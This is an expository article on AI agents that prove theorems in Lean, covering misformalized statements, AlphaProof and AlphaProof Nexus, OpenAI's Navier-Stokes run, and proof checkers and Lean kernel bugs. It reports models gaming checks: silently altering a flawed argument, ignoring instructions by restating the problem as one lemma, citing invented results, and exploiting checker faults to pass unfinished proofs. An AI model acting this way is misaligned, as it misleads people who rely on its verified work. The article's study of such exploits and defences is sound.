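$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \ \text{(paper)} \qquad\qquad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}} \ \text{(Lean)}$$

The paper's estimate needs four extra derivatives of F, and the Lean estimate needs five. Both arguments break the function into waves and add up a bound for each wave, but the Lean proof uses a series whose terms shrink faster, which requires one more derivative. The Lean estimate is therefore weaker, though evidently strong enough for the theorem. In the other example, a bound involving the fluid's pressure, the Lean proof uses a different method and proves a different inequality.

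An agent that has to produce a valid Lean proof has no reason to preserve a faulty argument. Bastounis and colleagues showed this with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof with the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

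These differences do not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down, but they do matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate, because Lean has checked only the five-derivative one. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. Their result is about all possible texts, so it does not prevent experts from checking one particular theorem.

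People also disagree about whether the official question was the right one. Liu calls the forced version less interesting than the unforced one and says that people expect it to be much easier. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took the decision not to claim the prize as a sign of how OpenAI rated the result against the prize's criteria. Fefferman, who wrote those four statements, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". The formal statement seems to be a fair version of what he wrote, so the complaint about forcing is about the official description. The proof that Buckmaster and Alpöge posted in November concerns the unforced version, but they have not released its numerical part.

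### How many formal statements are defective

The maintainers of Formal Conjectures audited 100 statements from an early release, most of them solved problems and supporting facts, and found 14 that did not match their source. Seven of the 14 were at least as hard as the intended problem, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. The maintainers call 14 percent a lower bound. The 291 corrections amount to only about 4 percent of the library's current size, so they probably understate the number of errors.

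Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over five widely used collections of Lean problems, in 13 versions with about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, including 1,518 about possible division by zero and 796 about subtraction of natural numbers. A checker raises a warning whenever it cannot establish, for example, that a divisor is nonzero, so most warnings are not proven errors. For 398 warnings, the checkers also produced a machine-checkable proof of the defect. Half of those came from one collection, ProverBench, where many problems were declared as axioms, so a prover could simply cite the answer. FormalMath, the largest collection, had 141 proven defects among 5,560 problems, about 2.5%. The true rate is surely higher, because automatic checkers miss most errors of meaning.

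Defects in the formal statements can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of them before the correction, and afterwards one solved three and the other solved two. In another collection, the provers' scores fell after people repaired statements that were too weak.

The share of defective statements on a list of open problems is a poor guide to their share among the ones an agent solves. A real open problem is usually hard, but a broken version of it may be easy, so an agent working through a long list will tend to solve the broken ones first. The three weak statements in DeepMind's audit would hardly affect a score on 100 solved problems. On an equally long list of open problems where the agent can solve only 2 percent of the real questions, three easy defective statements would outnumber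 the real questions it solves.

### Catching a wrong statement

The cheapest safeguard is to test a definition on values that people already know. The triangular numbers begin 1, 3, 6, and here the author has typed a minus sign for a plus:

```lean
def triangular (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n * (n - 1) / 2
example : triangular 3 = 6 := by decide   -- Lean rejects this: the value is 3
```

DeepMind used such *test lemmas* for the OEIS conjectures, which a language model had translated into Lean. Before AlphaProof Nexus could attempt a conjecture, it had to prove that the formal definition gave the first few terms of the sequence. Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 test statements, more than a quarter of the library. But these tests mostly check the definitions, not the conjecture built from them. If the author writes "for every N" instead of "for every large N", all the tests may still pass. For this reason,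 people also reviewed the OEIS proofs before counting 44 of them.

Another safeguard is to try to prove both the statement and its negation. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly do this with AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind prover, and most of the results they inspect turn out to be misformalizations. For example, AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a draft of Erdős problem 918, which helped to expose the confusion between "at most" and "exactly". A surprisingly easy proof is therefore a reason to reread the question. This method catches only mistakes that make a statement easy to settle, so a wrong statement that is as hard as the right one will go undetected.

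A shared library also helps, because the statement exists before anyone has a proof to defend. After Alpöge announced his results on the Jacobian conjecture and the six-dimensional sphere, others confirmed both against statements already in Formal Conjectures. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, urged the Lean community to prepare such files for many open problems, so that everyone would agree on what had to be proved. Rute also warned that the statements themselves could be wrong. An error in a shared file affects everyone who uses the file, but more people may notice the error.

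In the end an expert has to read the statement. An expert who waits for a proof has fewer statements to read. DeepMind's team had to read only the statements that AlphaProof Nexus had settled, not all 353 that it attempted. Language models can help with the reading, but they have not been reliable so far. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the known errors, but about three of every four warnings were false alarms. Mickus and Petkevičius cite newer results in which 17.9 percent of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved were too weak. GPT-6 Sol never approved a weak statement, but it approved only 52.4 percent of the good ones.

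Mickus and Petkevičius propose that auditors give every theorem two scores from 0 to 4, one for how complete its proof is and one for how much credit it deserves. For a finished proof, the credit is

$$L_{\text{credit}} = \min(L_{\text{proof}},\ \text{cap}),$$

where the cap is 4 if the statement matches its source, 2 if it covers only a special case, and 0 if it is weaker in some other way or about something else. A well-known inequality says that √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2 for all a and b that are not negative. If an agent proves this only for a and b of at least 1, it scores 3 for the proof and 0 for credit.

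The method was applied to ten linked projects that aim to formalize faster ways of multiplying whole numbers. The platform marked five as proved, but only three of those established the full claim. The other two covered only particular numerical values. In a separate session, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted. None of them brought its target any closer, and two described the wrong arrangement of the data. One person did all the grading, so nobody yet knows whether a second auditor would agree.

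Under this scheme, an auditor needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses, not the lemmas inside the proof. This makes even enormous proofs manageable. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, but reviewers could compare its final statement with the definition `RiemannHypothesis` that Mathlib already contained.

Most theorems do not already have such a definition. In the discussion that Rute started, the mathematician Timothy Chow pointed out that an obscure lemma in a new preprint is considerably harder to vet than a famous conjecture, because an average referee will struggle to confirm that the Lean version matches the written one. An agent that chooses its own questions will mostly produce statements of this kind, which nobody has read before.

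## How the agent searches for a proof

Once the question is in Lean, the agent can write the proof in Lean from the start, so that the software rejects each bad step immediately, or it can work out an argument in ordinary language and translate it into Lean at the end. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built in 2024, writes Lean from the start, and its successor still uses AlphaProof as a tool.

### AlphaProof

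AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position is the list of remaining goals, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals are left. DeepMind took the idea from AlphaZero, its program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself.

The agent uses a neural network with 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Given the current goals, the network proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. It learned first from about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics, and then from about 300,000 individual steps in Mathlib's human-written proofs (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

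To do better than imitate those proofs, the network needed practice, and people had written far too few problems in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained its language model Gemini to translate ordinary problems into Lean, a task called *autoformalization*. Gemini turned about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, including many different translations of the same problem. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, Gemini translated 60 percent correctly at the first attempt, so the 80 million must include many mistranslations. A mistranslation can make work on an open problem useless, but it does little harm to an exercise, because the result is still a precise statement that the network can practice proving or disproving.

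The training repeated one cycle millions of times:

1. A program picks a statement and tells a copy of the network, at random, either to prove it or to disprove it.
2. The copy searches until it succeeds or uses up its budget.
3. Lean checks the result.
4. The network trains on the steps of successful proofs and disproofs, and the failures are thrown away.

The program gives priority to statements that the network solves on some attempts but not others, because the network learns little from exercises it always or never solves. Only the kernel checks the proofs, so nobody has to mark 80 million exercises, and a proof that looks convincing but fails the check earns no reward. This training, a form of reinforcement learning, took the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. Producing the exercises took more computing than learning from them.

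To prove a new theorem, AlphaProof builds a tree with the theorem at the root. Each branch is a tactic that leads to a new list of goals. AlphaProof follows the tree from the root to the end of a branch, tries several tactics there, drops those that Lean rejects, and records the network's estimate for the resulting goals. It then starts again from the root. At each fork it favors tactics with good estimates, but it gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried, so that one bad early guess does not use up the whole search budget.

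Some tactics, such as `apply And.intro`, split a goal into parts that must all be proved. AlphaProof works on the hardest part first, because proving the easier parts is useless if the hardest one can't be proved. It rates a split by the part that needs the most steps. If one tactic leaves parts that need 3 and 20 more steps, and another leaves parts that need 11 and 12, AlphaProof ranks the second tactic higher, although both leave 23 steps in total.

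When a long search fails, AlphaProof can train on the problem itself. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. For example, if the problem is to find every function with some property, one variant might be to find only the function's value at zero. A copy of the network then trains on these variants and the original. By proving easier variants, the network can learn a trick it needs for the original.

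This helps, but it takes a lot of computing. On 258 past Olympiad problems, none of them in geometry, AlphaProof solved 33 percent with two minutes on one chip per problem and 44 percent with twelve hours. Training on variants raised the share to 54 percent with the equivalent of 50 days on one chip, and to 58 percent with 500 days. Even then AlphaProof solved only 20 percent of the combinatorics problems, against 73 percent in algebra and 76 percent in number theory.

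### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. Experts translated five of the problems into Lean by hand. They left the sixth, a geometry problem, to a separate system called AlphaGeometry 2 because Mathlib lacked many of the definitions such problems need.

Several problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini first guessed 500 answers to each. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each guess. This eliminated 99 percent of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98 percent of those to problem 2, but only 7 percent of those to problem 6. AlphaProof then spent two to three days on each problem, training on variants of it, and proved the correct answers to all three, including problem 6, which only five contestants had solved.

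AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

AlphaProof's proofs can be very hard to read. The training rewarded short proofs but not clear ones. In their supplement, Hubert and colleagues print a proof about an integral. The kernel accepts the proof even though it includes a pointless separate case for the possibility that there are no real numbers.

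### AlphaProof Nexus

By 2026, general language models could write Lean well enough that DeepMind built its next system around one. In AlphaProof Nexus, the model Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a whole Lean file instead of picking one tactic at a time. The file starts with the theorem, a `sorry` where the proof should be, and markers around the parts that the agent may change. The simplest version of the agent then works in a loop:

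1. The model thinks about the problem in ordinary language and edits the file. It might state two lemmas, prove the theorem from them, and leave each lemma as `sorry`.
2. Lean compiles the file. If there is an error, the model reads the message and revises.
3. If the session ends with a `sorry` still in the file, the model adds a comment about what it has learned, and a new session continues from there.
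4. When no `sorry` is left, a program called SafeVerify checks the file against the original theorem, much as Comparator does in Epoch AI's test.

Several copies of this loop run side by side without communicating, and all of them stop when one finds a proof.

The full version adds two things. The first is AlphaProof, which the model can call to work on a single goal. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A disproof shows that the current plan cannot work. On Erdős problem 125, about sums of numbers with restricted digits, AlphaProof proved all but one of the goals in the model's plan. The model split the remaining goal into three lemmas, and AlphaProof proved all three.

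The other addition is a shared pool of unfinished files, or *sketches*, so that one copy of the agent can continue where another stopped. The agent needs to tell which sketches are promising. AlphaEvolve, which improves programs, can run each program and score it, but a proof either passes or fails. Counting the gaps does not help much, because a sketch with one `sorry` may be further from a proof than a sketch with ten.

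A cheaper Gemini model therefore ranks seven sketches at a time by how clear the strategy is, how plausible the remaining goals are, and how novel the approach is. The system converts these rankings into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A 400-point lead means the model should rank the higher-rated sketch above the other about ten times out of eleven.

The agent does not always continue from the sketch with the highest rating. It takes the 64 best and picks the one with the highest value of

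$$\text{score} = q + 0.2\,\frac{\sqrt{V}}{v+1},$$

where q is the sketch's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is the number of times the agent has already picked it, and V is the total number of picks for all 64. Suppose V is 100. A sketch with a rating of 0.9 that the agent has picked 19 times scores 0.9 + 0.2 × 10/20 = 1.0. A new sketch with a rating of only 0.6 scores 0.6 + 0.2 × 10/1 = 2.6, so the agent tries the new one. After four picks, its score has dropped to about 1.0 as well. This keeps the agent from spending everything on a sketch that the ratings happen to favor.

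### The simplest agent solved the same nine problems

DeepMind used the full version for its large trial on Erdős problems, and it solved nine. The researchers then ran four agents on those nine problems: one with only the basic loop, one that added AlphaProof, one that added the shared pool, and one that added both.

The basic agent solved all nine problems. Chaudhuri reports that the full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest, 125 and 138, but roughly twice as expensive on most of the others. The shared pool needs many copies to be worthwhile. When only one copy at a time used it, the agent did worse than the basic loop.

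The language model mattered far more than these additions. With either of two smaller Gemini models in place of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the basic agent solved none of the nine in 100 attempts at each. AlphaProof, the specialized prover that had earned a silver medal less than two years earlier, had become an optional tool for a general model. Searching on its own, without training on variants, it also solved none of the nine.

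The comparison covers only problems that the full agent had already solved. This favors the full agent, which makes the basic agent's result more impressive, but it also means nobody knows which agent would solve more of the other 344 statements. When DeepMind planned the trial, it chose the full agent because simpler loops did poorly on competition problems. The models then improved, and Chaudhuri expects the full agent's remaining advantage to shrink as they improve further.

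### How the failures looked

The researchers also examined a random sample of the problems that the agent did not solve, reading the sketches with the highest Elo ratings. Many had pushed the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma, as in this invented example, where `Hard n` stands for some difficult claim about n:

```lean
lemma key_step (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) : Hard n := by sorry
theorem target (n : ℕ) (h : 3 ≤ n) : Hard n := key_step n h
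```

The theorem looks finished except for one lemma, but that lemma restates the entire problem, because "greater than 2" and "at least 3" mean the same thing for whole numbers. The researchers told the model not to do this, but it continued.

Other sketches relied on lemmas marked `sorry` that the model described as results from the literature. When the researchers looked for these results, they found that the model had invented them.

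These sketches had the highest ratings, so the model that ranked them had not penalized either fault enough. Those ranking errors could do little damage, because the ratings only decide where the agent searches next, and a file that still contains `sorry` never counts as a proof. A confident reference to an invented theorem is much harder to notice in a prose paper.

### A worked example: Erdős problem 12(i)

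One of the nine solved questions had been open since 1970, when Erdős and Sárközy asked whether an infinite set A of positive whole numbers can meet two conditions. No member a may divide the sum b + c of two different larger members. This rules out a set containing 3, 4 and 5, for example, because 3 divides 4 + 5. The set must also not be too sparse:

$$\liminf_{N\to\infty}\frac{|A\cap\{1,\dots,N\}|}{\sqrt N}>0.$$

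The top of the fraction counts the members of A up to N. The condition means that, for all large N, this count is at least some fixed fraction of √N. Up to a million, for instance, the set should have roughly a thousand members, or some fixed fraction of that. Adding members to meet this condition makes the other condition harder to satisfy, because each new member creates new sums that a smaller member might divide.

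The agent built A out of blocks that lie far apart. If a block starts at P, its members lie between P and 1.1P. Suppose a, b and c are in the same block, and b and c are larger than a. Then b + c is more than 2a. It is also less than 3a, because b + c is at most 2.2P while 3a is at least 3P. No multiple of a lies strictly between 2a and 3a, so a cannot divide b + c.

When b or c lies in a later block, the agent's proof uses remainders. Each block gets its own odd prime. All the block's members are multiples of that prime, and they leave a remainder of 1 when divided by the prime of any earlier block. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that such numbers exist and recur at regular intervals:

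| Block | Multiples of | Remainder 1 when divided by | Smallest such numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (no earlier block) | 3, 6, 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 10, 25, 40 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 and 5 | 91, 196, 301 |
| 4 | 11 | 3, 5 and 7 | 946, 2101, 3256 |

The actual blocks use much larger numbers of each kind. Suppose a is in block 2, so it is a multiple of 5. If b is also in block 2 and c is in a later block, then b + c leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. If both are in later blocks, the remainder is 2. Either way, 5 does not divide b + c, so a cannot divide it either. The same argument works for every block. The primes must be odd because 2 would divide a sum whose remainder is 2.

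For the second condition, each block has about √P′ members, where P′ is the start of the next block. Between the two blocks, N is at most P′, so A has at least about √N members up to N. Once N enters the next block, it is less than 2P′, so the count is at least about √(N/2). The fraction in the condition therefore never falls much below 0.7.

This works only if a block has room for √P′ members. The agent placed them according to numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1. There are $2^k$ such numbers with up to k digits, and the agent chose the blocks so that P′ is not much larger than $3^k$. The square root of $3^k$ is about $1.73^k$, which is less than $2^k$, so there is enough room.

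The published proof gives a different reason for using these digits: no three of the numbers are equally spaced, which rules out b + c = 2a. This precaution is unnecessary because b and c are both larger than a, so their sum is always greater than 2a. The kernel accepts unnecessary steps, so an agent's proof may be more complicated than the theorem requires. After DeepMind shared the result, someone pointed out that a small change to a construction in the 1970 paper would have answered the question.

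### Arguing in ordinary language first

The model in AlphaProof Nexus writes its reasoning in ordinary language, but Lean checks each edit the model makes. Other agents write a complete argument in prose and use Lean only at the end or not at all.

Working in prose can be much faster. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof needed days for each of its problems. A year later, an OpenAI model wrote prose proofs within the contest's time limits and scored 35 points out of 42. Google's Gemini Deep Think got the same score.

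DeepMind built its agent Aletheia on Gemini Deep Think. One part of Aletheia writes a proof, another checks it for mistakes, and a third revises it, until the checker finds none. Liu recounts that eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research as a test, and that a majority of expert assessors accepted Aletheia's solutions to six. But the checker is itself a language model, and it misses many mistakes. Most of Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems that mathematicians graded were wrong.

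Liu helped build several agents that try to make such checking more reliable. In Rethlas, the checker is given only the finished proof, without the reasoning behind it, because a model tends to accept its own arguments. Danus extends this to a team of agents that prove small facts in prose. A separate agent checks each fact, and the accepted ones go into a shared collection. One run took about five days and produced 3,157 accepted facts, of which the final proof used 499. Its successor, Pharos, uses a stronger model and sets harder steps. In about 20 hours it found a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry, and only 4 of its 273 facts ended up in the proof.

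Sharing facts also spreads mistakes. If the checker accepts a false fact, other agents may spend hours building on it. Liu says this occasionally happened in Danus.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations is the largest search of this kind that a company has described in detail. On September 1, 2026, after hearing rumors that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and send messages within their group. Some of the groups working on Navier–Stokes tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down.

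OpenAI also gave its agents some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that such a fluid can break down even without an outside force. The company then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof as a starting point.

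Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. This worked roughly like the shared pool in AlphaProof Nexus, except that people decided when to share ideas. The successful group of around 10,000 agents reached its proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found the proof, then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version, which Liu puts at about 230,000 lines.

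The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million.

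People did not supply the proof, but they chose the problems, noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes more promising, moved the agents, and arranged the exchange of ideas. Because these decisions mattered, the run is good evidence of what a large team of agents can find with some direction, but weaker evidence of what it would find if people only set the problem.

### Translating a finished argument into Lean

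Someone with a prose proof still has to translate it into Lean. Aristotle, the prover that solved the easier version of Erdős problem 124, can do this translation and can also find its own proofs. It plans an argument in ordinary language, then proves the pieces in Lean using a trained search broadly similar to AlphaProof's. In January 2026, people used Aristotle to formalize prose proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro had written for several Erdős problems.

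In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) took an open problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014 and divided the work between two agents. The agents needed almost no human help. The first, Rethlas, wrote a prose proof using a key result by another mathematician, which it found with a search engine covering about 13.6 million mathematical statements. The second, Archon, translated the proof into Lean and filled several real gaps, some in the prose proof and some in the papers it cited.

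Long translations can go wrong even when every lemma is manageable. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that a research paper may need hundreds of linked definitions and lemmas in Lean, and a change to one definition can break proofs far away. An agent that cannot prove a lemma may also slightly change what the lemma states. After enough of these changes, the Lean file may prove something other than the paper's theorem.

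Their system keeps everything in one Lean file, with the prose version of each lemma next to its formal statement. One agent drafts the file with `sorry` in place of every proof. Another compares the main theorems with the original statements and reports any mismatch, but cannot edit the file. Other agents begin proving the lemmas only when the main statements are right, starting with lemmas that depend on nothing unproved. Each of these agents may change only a small part of the file, so a mistake stays local. A separate agent makes larger repairs.

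In three runs, the system formalized all seven main theorems of two papers on Erdős problems, proving 258 lemmas and theorems. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, on only two papers, but it suggests that how the work is organized matters a lot in a long translation.

### When to bring in Lean

DeepMind compared only agents that write Lean from the start, so its results do not show whether such agents find more proofs than agents that argue in prose. The clearest advantage of starting in Lean is catching mistakes early. An unfinished Lean proof also shows exactly what is missing, so mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus could go straight to the unproved goals in a failed attempt without checking the rest.

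Repeated checking can miss a mistake in a prose proof. Liu and two colleagues had an AI-assisted draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 55 years. Three leading AI systems found no error in twelve rounds of checking. A specialized checking agent, running on an older model, then found one that affected three places in the draft.

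The main advantage of prose is that an agent can use mathematics that nobody has yet put into Lean. Chaudhuri reports that AlphaProof Nexus succeeded mostly in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Mathlib is well developed and problems often break into manageable pieces. It also succeeded on some problems outside these areas, such as a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about fifteen years. But an agent working in Lean may first have to build theory that Mathlib lacks, as the unit distance counterexample required. Working in prose lets it put off that effort until it has an argument worth translating.

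The faster a proof can be translated into Lean, the more sense it makes to wait until the search is finished before translating. In the Navier–Stokes run, translation added only 17 hours to an 88-hour search. However, that translation revealed no fatal errors. If GPT-6 Astra had found one in an early lemma, much of the work of 10,000 agents would have been wasted. An agent writing Lean from the start might have discovered the error as soon as it tried to prove that lemma.

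## Checking that the proof is valid

When a mathematician finishes a proof in Lean, the editor shows two blue check marks beside the theorem. They mean that Lean's kernel has accepted a proof of the statement, given the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. This is enough for people checking their own work, but a file from an AI agent needs further checks because a Lean file is also a program. While Lean compiles it, the file can redefine notation, add results to Lean's list of proved theorems, and change other files on the computer.

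For this reason *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of Lean's manual, describes a series of stricter checks. For any proof whose author might be trying to cheat, it recommends Comparator, which Epoch AI uses in its benchmark. In May 2025 Rute called for a checker suited to AI-generated proofs, and Henrik Böving of the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, later wrote Comparator, originally for a series of AI competitions. When Rute asked in December 2025 whether anyone used it, he called it "at best, a beta version". That month the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk complained that ruling out a cheating proof took so many steps that it defeated one of the main purposes of Lean. Morrison (2025) replied that a result that passed both Comparator and an older tool, lean4checker, deserved a lot of confidence.

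### Five checks in order

The project must compile before the checks can begin. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that if no other file imports the one with the main theorem, the build can succeed without compiling it.

The first check is to compile the submission in isolation. Compiling a Lean file runs the code in it, so a malicious file could alter the trusted statement or Lean itself, making every later check worthless. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox, where the code can read the disk but write only to the project's build folder and the system's device files. It then exports the result as plain text and does the remaining checks outside the sandbox, without running the author's code again. Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, warns people not to compile the submission themselves beforehand, because that would give its code the access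 the sandbox blocks.

Next, Comparator checks that the submission proves the right theorem. Lean accepts this file, for instance:

```lean
def TheRiemannHypothesis : Prop := 2 + 2 = 4
theorem solved : TheRiemannHypothesis := rfl   -- no sorry and no axioms
```

To catch this, a person supplies a *challenge*, a trusted file that contains the theorem with `sorry` as its proof. Comparator compares the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on with those in the challenge. If the author has changed what a symbol or a name means, the submission no longer matches the challenge.

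The comparison is less useful when the challenge leaves a blank for the agent to fill. In a task of the form `?? ↔ P`, the agent should replace the blank with True or False. But it can instead write `P` and prove `P ↔ P`, which holds whether or not `P` is true. Comparator accepts that answer, so someone still has to read what the agent puts in the blank.

The third check lists the axioms the proof uses, which exposes any remaining `sorry` and any assumption the author added. Comparator makes its own list from the exported proof instead of using the usual command, `#print axioms`. That command is part of Lean's user interface, and Rute warned that it might have bugs. Comparator also rejects proofs that rely on Lean's compiler for a calculation, because separate checkers have no access to the compiler and cannot repeat the calculation.

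A fault in Lean once let unfinished proofs pass without the usual warning. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in 2025 to write Lean proofs, came to use it. The fault was outside the kernel, which never received a complete proof, but a program that only looks for error messages will count such a proof as finished. An axiom check catches this, because either `sorryAx` appears in the list of axioms or Lean cannot find the theorem. The model need not have been trying to cheat, because its training rewarded any proof that passed, including unfinished ones that used the fault.

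The fourth check runs the whole proof again in a fresh kernel, because Lean allows code to add a theorem to its list of accepted results without the kernel checking a proof. The rerun catches such theorems, as well as mistakes in how Lean tracks what the kernel has already checked, for example when it processes several proofs at once.

Finally, a second kernel, written separately, checks the same proof in case the first has a bug. The main alternative to Lean's own kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Comparator can run both and accept a proof only if neither rejects it.

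### SafeVerify and a malformed number

SafeVerify, which DeepMind used to check the results of AlphaProof Nexus, also compares a submission with a trusted file and replays the proof. Unlike Comparator, it reads Lean's compiled files without first converting them to text.

In January 2026, Hanson posted an invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that both SafeVerify and lean4checker accepted (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, 2026). The compiled file contained a malformed number that ordinary Lean code cannot produce, and the kernel computed contradictory results about its size. Hanson derived the theorem from that contradiction. The proof's axiom list contained only one entry, a standard axiom.

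Comparator rejected the proof. When it exported the file, the malformed number turned into an ordinary one, and the contradiction disappeared. SafeVerify's developer published a fix five and a half hours after Hanson's post. SafeVerify was supposed to ban the kind of definition Hanson had used, but it checked for such definitions only after an earlier step had removed them.

The fix covered this case, but Böving expected many similar ones. A program that loads a compiled file copies its contents into memory without validating them, so someone with enough skill could probably plant other kinds of malformed data. He thought the only consistent defense was not to load those files.

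Speed is one reason to accept a weaker check. The company Axiom Math offers a checker that trusts the Lean environment so that it can process many proofs quickly. Its *verify_proof* warns that "a sufficiently creative adversary" could fool the checker, and recommends slower tools for untrusted code. It is sensible to screen proofs with the fast checker and save Comparator for those that matter. During training, however, a model learns to satisfy whichever checker gives the reward, so it may learn to exploit a fault in the fast checker long before anyone runs the slower one.

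### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Comparator and a second kernel can fail too. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, wrote a postmortem, excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

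The fault concerned inductive types, which define a new kind of object in Lean by listing the ways to build one. The natural numbers, for example, are 0 and whatever you get by adding 1 to a natural number. For some of the more complicated definitions, the kernel creates a simpler auxiliary version. In doing so, it dropped certain parts that seemed to play no role, without ever checking them. Those parts could contain a meaningless expression, and Kumar's file used one to prove a contradiction.

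Lean normally checks a definition before it reaches the kernel, and that check would have caught the expression. Kumar's file avoided it by sending the definition straight to the kernel. Nanoda inspected the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept the particular expression in Kumar's file. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so the current version of nanoda rejected the proof.

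Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on July 28, when the false proof had been public for three days. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day in *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

Kumar believes the two bugs were found so close together by coincidence, but he could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs. Both kernels accepted the file because it combined two separate faults. Someone attacking a system of several checkers can look for this kind of combination.

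### More faults in 2026

The Collatz bug was one of at least eight faults that Lean's developers fixed between late July and mid-September, each of which could make Lean accept a false proof. The notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) list five. Two of them, including the Collatz bug, affected people who used Comparator with only Lean's own kernel. Patrick Hulin found another of the five with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixed it on July 22. The notes for *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) add three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found using the company's internal models.

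| What went wrong | What still caught a false proof | Release with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel did not reject a stray variable inside a definition | Comparator | July 22 |
| The kernel skipped part of an inductive type (the Collatz bug) | the current version of nanoda | July 28 |
| The kernel failed to recognize some types as propositions | nanoda | August 10 |
| The kernel's answers about equality depended on the order of earlier questions | nanoda | September 14 |
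| The kernel treated a type it could not classify as an ordinary type | probably lean4lean, but not nanoda | September 14 |
| A counter in Lean's memory management overflowed | kernels that do not use Lean's memory management | September 14 |

The equality bug came from a reasonable shortcut. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal, and it stored the results to save time. If it had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it accepted that A equals C without checking. This inference is mathematically valid, but the kernel's equality test is deliberately incomplete and sometimes fails to recognize equal expressions. The kernel could therefore reject "A equals C" if it checked that first, but accept it after checking the other two equalities. A carefully built file used this inconsistency to derive a contradiction. The kernel now stores results only for the exact pairs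 it has compared.

Other parts of Lean can also fail. In September the security company Trail of Bits announced a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that received Lean's blue check marks. According to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the fault was in a function that cuts up text, not in the kernel. The company found the fault while trying GPT-5.6 for code review.

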